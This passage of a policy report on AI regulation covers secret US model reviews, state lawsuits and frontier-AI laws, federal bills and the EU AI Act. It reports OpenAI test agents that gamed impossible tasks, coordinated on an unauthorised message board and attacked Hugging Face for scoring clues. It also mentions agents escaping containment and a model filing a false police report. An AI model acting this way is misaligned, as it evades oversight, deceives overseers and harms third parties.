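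Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested, or giving one political party early access to a model before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made people wonder whether June's order was partly revenge, and the government couldn't easily disprove this without publishing its reasons. "No law. No process. No oversight," said Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI.

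Large companies may mind the framework's secrecy less than they claim. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they have read the framework, while most open-source developers have not. A start-up hoping to build a leading closed model also has to guess at rules that its biggest competitors discussed with the officials who wrote them.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's tests would help developers train models to pass them, and might show attackers which techniques the agency considers most dangerous. An emergency can also require action within hours, before any normal procedure could finish. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

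The Atlantic Council's proposal is meant to keep decisions fast while restoring some accountability. The technical details could stay classified, but the government would publish the criteria for restricting a model. Officials would have to send a written finding of harm to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless they had new evidence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, would do the evaluation instead of the intelligence agencies. The expiry rule wouldn't have helped Anthropic, which had Fable 5 back after nineteen days, but a written finding would have helped because the company and outside experts could have responded to it.

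Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. In June, it objected to how officials used that kind of power. Amodei had asked for such a law before the order arrived, so the company's position seems less like a convenient response to losing its flagship product.

### A request to stop doing mathematics

In December the government's involvement extended to research that was not yet part of any release. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because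 it feared China might steal the results.

The New York Times also reported the request in early December, and said the NSA wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency. The companies' discoveries had also contributed to a public warning on 2 December, in which the NSA advised organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

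Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies would not publish their methods.

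In the statement, the companies defended the research and did not announce a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside America can do the same research. But they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", so they were no longer making decisions about disclosure, at least, on their own.

Executive Order 14409 covers access to models and gives the NSA no power over what a company's researchers study. The request looks more like the agency's arrangement with academic cryptographers in the 1980s, which was also voluntary. It has a better chance of working this time because three companies are easier to persuade than a whole academic field, and because the government has shown that it can punish a company that displeases it. But the request can't bind a foreign laboratory that finds the same weaknesses.

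VandeHei considered the government's handling of the discovery "smart, proactive thinking", and in this case he may well be right. Early publication could have exposed bank payments and private messages before anybody had time to replace the encryption. But the discovery stayed secret for months, and people outside a few companies and agencies had no chance to question how long the delay should be.

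On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies have not said publicly whether they stopped any of the work.

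## What do American lawsuits and laws require of developers?

California's SB 53 is the only American law written for frontier AI that is in force in December 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no such law. But AI developers also have to obey much older laws against deceptive selling, defective products and public nuisances. State officials used those laws against OpenAI several times in 2026, most ambitiously after its agents broke into another company in July.

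### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by giving tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks. The agents were supposed to be unable to reach one another. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they discovered one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the next few days for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score the test, and less for the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

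OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

METR's inquiry shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. The team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free use of its models. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence. But the company chose which dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. A later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems was off limits. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also write that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

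An attorney general with a subpoena doesn't need an invitation.

### Suing without an AI statute

Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

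California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. One is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, even though it had ignored or missed signs that agents were already escaping. If he can prove this, OpenAI could be held liable for its public statements about safety. SB 53 already required the company to publish a safety framework, but the unfair competition law also covers misleading claims that a company makes voluntarily.

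Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the whole community. A judge who agrees can order the defendant to remove the danger. Lawyers have greatly broadened the use of this old idea, with mixed results. California local governments used it against makers of lead paint and got a $305 million settlement in 2019, but two years later Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. It is hard to predict how a court will treat a badly contained AI experiment.

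OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that OpenAI won't give details of all these incidents and has answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. None of his allegations has been tried yet. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That last point is a reasonable argument for regulating the whole industry, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

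Four days before California filed its suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents at Anthropic, including a false report that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, so the Unfair Competition Law requires them to have lost money or property as a result of the practices they challenge.

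Other states have sued over ChatGPT itself, starting with Florida on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the state's claims, which include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability. To win on negligence, Florida has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and its attorney general wants Altman held personally liable.

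Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. These cases fit consumer law better than the Hugging Face case does, because they involve a product that allegedly hurt people who used it. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

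The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally, has been investigating too. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it gets an order governing the company's future conduct, often by agreement and often for 20 years, and can seek heavy fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models, so the FTC could end up setting safety rules for individual developers without a new statute.

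### Where lawsuits fall short

Courts are slow. The lead paint case started in 2000 and took 19 years to settle. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but only if the plaintiffs show early on that they will probably win and that waiting would cause serious harm. That is hard to prove about a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

Negligence law normally requires an actual injury, and the plaintiff must connect it to something the company did. The company will blame the criminal if someone uses its model to help plan a crime, or the system's owner if its agent damages a poorly protected computer system. After a near miss like the one in July, the company that was attacked and a few public officials may be the only ones with a claim worth bringing.

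Liability also works poorly for very large disasters. Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, and it plans an experiment with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $500 million. A company that cares only about its own money will spend no more than that on prevention, a tenth of what the danger would justify.

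Another weakness of cases based on deception is that a company can protect itself by promising less. Anthropic already describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. If Bonta wins, lawyers at other companies will probably want more such wording. A law can prevent developers from saying nothing by requiring them to publish a safety framework, which is roughly what California, New York and Illinois have done.

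### Three state laws and the frameworks they enforce

All three laws require a large developer to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to assess its models for dangerous capabilities. The table draws on CSIS and on two summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (both 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
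|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | No, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | No, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Yes, every year from 2028 |
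| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would be less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when it went public in November, and the bad publicity would probably hurt the company more.

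The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under California's law, the only frontier AI law in force, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the most alarming AI accidents so far, but as far as anyone knows it injured nobody. It was therefore a borderline case, reportable only if it fell under a separate clause about models that deceive their own developers.

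None of the three laws lets an official stop a release. California's legislature passed a much tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a means of shutting their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills it studied. It also found that New York's legislators took compulsory outside evaluation out of the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. FPF's *California's SB 53* adds that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write rules on the act's key definitions. In the final version, a state department only recommends changes to the legislature.

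A developer therefore decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and the law requires it to do what it said it would. It can also change its framework, but under SB 53 it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the act came into force, and SB 53 did not prevent it. Still, the act improves on a purely voluntary framework, because ignoring a published promise is now illegal and any withdrawal must be public.

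It is less clear whether California can tell if a company is keeping its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the act "does a little, not enough."

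Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, they see the act as a way to gather evidence when governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Officials who regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting exposes the public to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims.

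In this view, much depends on decisions California has yet to make about which companies the act should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort important incident reports from trivial ones. An attorney general cannot enforce a framework that says only that the company will test "appropriately." Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They call SB 53 a first step and say others should follow.

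Their list of what California still needs includes much of the verification named in the study's title, so they and ARI disagree less than they first seem to. The contributors' careers also illustrate how few people have the necessary expertise. Since finishing the study, one author has joined Anthropic and another the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. One adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

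### Should Congress override the states?

Congress can replace all three state laws at any time because federal law prevails over state law, a principle called federal preemption. A federal law wouldn't have to be as strict as the state laws, so a weak one could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

The Trump administration has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on them and dropped it. In December the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still needs the courts to strike these laws down or Congress to override them.

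State AI laws are so far similar enough that a company could write one framework for all of them, which weakens the usual argument for federal preemption, that companies can't follow 50 different rulebooks. A better argument is that a state such as California that stopped a model would probably stop it for the whole country, even though most Americans can't vote there. The history of steamboats also supports federal action, since state safety laws achieved little when boats kept crossing state lines. But California has more power over AI than Louisiana had over steamboats, because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

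In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have created federal rules for frontier developers and blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI (FPF, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

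*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society groups and labour groups all opposed the bill, but called it the best chance yet for serious federal action. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that its preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. Three years is also a long time in this field. Anthropic announced Mythos less than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

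The draft was never formally introduced, but it led to a narrower bill. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, would have required developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. Each would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. A federally licensed private verifier would also have judged whether the very largest developers' frameworks were good enough.

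The bill's test for "good enough" was loose, because a model passed if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could have justified a great deal of danger. The bill also defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it let the regulator raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not have covered them. It was stricter than California's law on incidents, because it would have counted any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

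Eleven AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

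On 29 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill to give the federal government 45 days of access to AI models before their release. He could do this alone because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The objection meant that the bill couldn't pass without a debate, but it doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

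Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Many people who worry about AI safety were angry. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the bill unfavourably with the July version of the FRONTIER Act and collects the main objections.

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators would certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, who critiqued the Great American AI Act, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Similar competition made steamboat inspectors lenient under the 1838 act.

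The draft would also make it hard to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

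The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done. It would go further than that act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model's development. The clause could well have obstructed a suit like the one the advocacy groups filed in November, which asks a state court to halt development.

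Hashim does prefer the draft to FRONTIER on the security of companies' systems, and on models that escape containment or automate AI research. There is also a fair case for involving a judge, since a hearing would have forced officials to produce evidence before they took Fable 5 offline in June. But a company can get that protection from a quick appeal to a court after an emergency order, without a rule that leaves a dangerous model on sale during the litigation.

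Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei's proposal of 30 November sounds stronger, since it would let the government block a training run as well as a release. But the leaked draft is still useful evidence of what the company asked for when it didn't expect the public to read it. A company can mean many things when it says it wants regulation, and this draft would have given Anthropic a national rule, lenient audits and a chance to argue its case in court.

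### The bills of November and December

Support for preempting state AI laws faded surprisingly fast. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised act sets a federal minimum, which states may exceed, and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

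The same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published the outline of a SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy liked that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. States' rights are a traditional Republican cause, so leaving that room may win over some of the votes that a stricter law would need.

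Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act soon afterwards. Hashim and colleagues point out that all three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much the government does itself:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, the private verifiers that the July bill would have licensed.
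- The MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but a developer couldn't release an advanced model without approval. This would turn the informal system of 2026 into an open one with a legal basis.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as at Hugging Face.

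SAFE's liability rule would remove one difficulty with ordinary lawsuits, because a victim might not have to prove that the developer had been careless. The rule wouldn't help if a disaster caused more damage than the developer could pay for, which is presumably why the bill also lets officials halt a model in an emergency.

California's legislature has moved in the same direction. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving the state emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills that legislators introduced on 7 December, the first day of their new session.

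AB 1 would require developers to deal with severe risks before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign the evaluators, so developers couldn't choose a lenient one. The Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 27, developers would report every month how much computing power they use for research, serving customers and reducing risks, and independent checkers would verify the figures. The same office could cap the computing power used for frontier research and require a minimum share for safety.

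None of the proposals in this table is law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could block a model? | Would stronger state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unfinished in September | The federal government | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked; the company promised revisions | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked | No, for laws on frontier AI |
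| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not passed | The new regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Not passed | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes |
| California AB 1 | Just introduced | California's Office of Emergency Services | It would be a state law |
| California SB 27 | Just introduced | The same office, which could delay internal use for AI research | It would be a state law |

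Any federal bill that hasn't passed by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even if SAFE passed early in 2027, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, until the second half of 2028, though its emergency powers would begin almost at once.

California may be quicker. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the November report into effect, and Bonta is sponsoring both bills. But a California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, which would mean 2028. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of the bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement might begin in 2027. For AB 1 to apply before 2028, legislators would have to pass it as an urgency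 measure, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

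## Who writes and checks the technical rules?

Legislators seldom know enough about AI to write detailed safety rules, so they usually set a general duty and leave the details to specialists. Many of those specialists work for AI developers or used to, so developers can still help write the rules even when they are legally required to follow them.

The European Union has gone furthest with this arrangement. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the act itself is vague about how safe a model has to be.

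### From Article 55 to a company's own thresholds

Article 55 of the act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Among other duties, the developer must assess and mitigate the systemic risks the model could create in the EU. The article doesn't specify how to do this or how much risk is too much.

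A Code of Practice supplies the method. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments from developers, campaign groups and other researchers. One of the vice-chairs was Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie study of California's SB 53. The part on safety, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), commits a developer to writing a safety framework. Before it puts a model on the market, the developer also has to work through four steps:

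1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the developer has written and justified in its framework.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again.

Most of this was familiar to the leading developers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the required framework is essentially the document companies already had under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons, with its ASL-3 safeguards, could serve as one of the risk tiers that the Code asks for. So for a duty imposed by Article 55, Anthropic can write the threshold, run the test and judge the result itself.

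The main difference is that a regulator now sees the framework. A signatory must send the unredacted text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The same applies to every update, which must come with an explanation of what changed and why. If a signatory drops a promise, as Anthropic did in February, the AI Office can ask whether the weaker framework still satisfies the act.

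The Code also requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". This should put pressure on a company that falls behind its competitors. It gives less protection if they all relax their standards together, which is roughly what happened in the offshore oil industry before the Deepwater Horizon spill.

### What signing is worth

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the act by following the Code, which takes less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

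Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency and copyright chapters, and TechInformed reported that the company criticised the Code for "overreach". The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, haven't signed, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

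Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still obey the act, and may find it harder to prove that they do. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which is an exaggeration but not baseless. The Code works like the voluntary schemes in the economists' models, where companies cooperate because the alternative is worse. Here the alternative is already law, so the threat doesn't depend on whether a bill passes.

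### The Commission's powers since August

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

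The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing to answer a request for information can by itself bring a fine. The office can also negotiate with a company before imposing anything and make the company's promises legally binding. That would be a good way to secure commitments that developers can otherwise rewrite.

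The office started fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

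A developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to launch a model in Europe, so the office will usually be reacting to one that people already use, and a recall may come too late.

The office is also small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the Code for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold or find a better test, the office could spend much of its time on models no longer near the frontier.

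Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Even if OpenAI had an excuse, such as a dispute over whether a test counts, the episode shows how much the office depends on what developers tell it.

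### Why the European standards are late

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling machinery, rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the act, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. The Code is partly a stopgap until someone writes such a standard for general-purpose models.

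In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. National standards bodies send experts to a joint committee, which drafts each standard. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft. If the Commission finds the standard good enough, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The legal presumption applies only after that publication.

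The original deadline was April 2025, and the committee missed it. The Commission had made its request a year before legislators finished the act, so the experts started work while the text was still changing. They work by consensus, and many are volunteers with other jobs. The subject was also unfamiliar, because product standards normally deal with things like the strength of a cable, and these had to cover risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure so that a draft with enough support could skip the final vote.

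The missing standards helped persuade the EU to postpone the law. Christoph recounts that the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that legislators settled on December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The previous date was August 2026.

Company employees make up much of the standards committees, so some of the people who were late work for firms that gained from the delay. Consensus among dozens of experts is slow anyway, so the delay need not have been deliberate. But a government that relies on private experts to write its rules has to wait for them to finish. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

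### Voluntary texts that acquire legal force

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation sets a policy, makes particular people responsible, assesses risks, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. An outside certifier can confirm that it does these things. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do, so a certificate is stronger evidence that a company is well organised than that its models are safe.

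The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies don't have to follow it, and NIST's *Super intelligence* page still describes the agency's job as research, testing, guidelines and standards, not enforcement.

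Legislators can give such texts legal weight by referring to them in laws. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that discovers its own violation if it has substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They don't have to follow any particular one, but a company that ignores a widely used standard has to defend that choice in public.

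The phrase about industry consensus gives the Frontier Model Forum a chance to influence how the law is applied. The forum publishes reports on subjects such as assessing dangerous capabilities, and its members can ignore them without penalty. But if a report becomes accepted as good practice, a court or an attorney general might use it to judge a developer that never joined the forum. The forum's members would then have written part of the law for their competitors, without the public comment period that a government agency normally has to hold.

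### CAISSI's independence

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal body. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models under agreements with developers and helps develop testing methods, but it can't block a release.

The administration hired a director for CAISSI in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

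On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

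Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry, though no public evidence shows that it has. But the White House would receive any worrying test results, and it also promotes American AI and has promised not to limit its development. The US road safety agency also answers to politicians, but it publishes its crash tests, so outsiders would notice if a dangerous car got a good score. Outsiders can't check AI test results in this way while CAISSI's reports stay private.

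Other people see an advantage in the move, since officials closer to the president might get more attention and money. CAISSI needs more money, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It also needs attention, because a test result does little good if nobody with power reads it. A better arrangement would let CAISSI brief the White House quickly, under a statute that protected its director from dismissal and required CAISSI to publish its findings, except for dangerous details.

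### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs access to the company's models and records, the expertise to understand them, and enough independence to report bad news. It also needs a standard that distinguishes a pass from a failure. The table compares four kinds of checker on these points.

| Checker | Access | Competence | Independence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand it by law | Small evaluation unit | Public body | The act and the Code of Practice |
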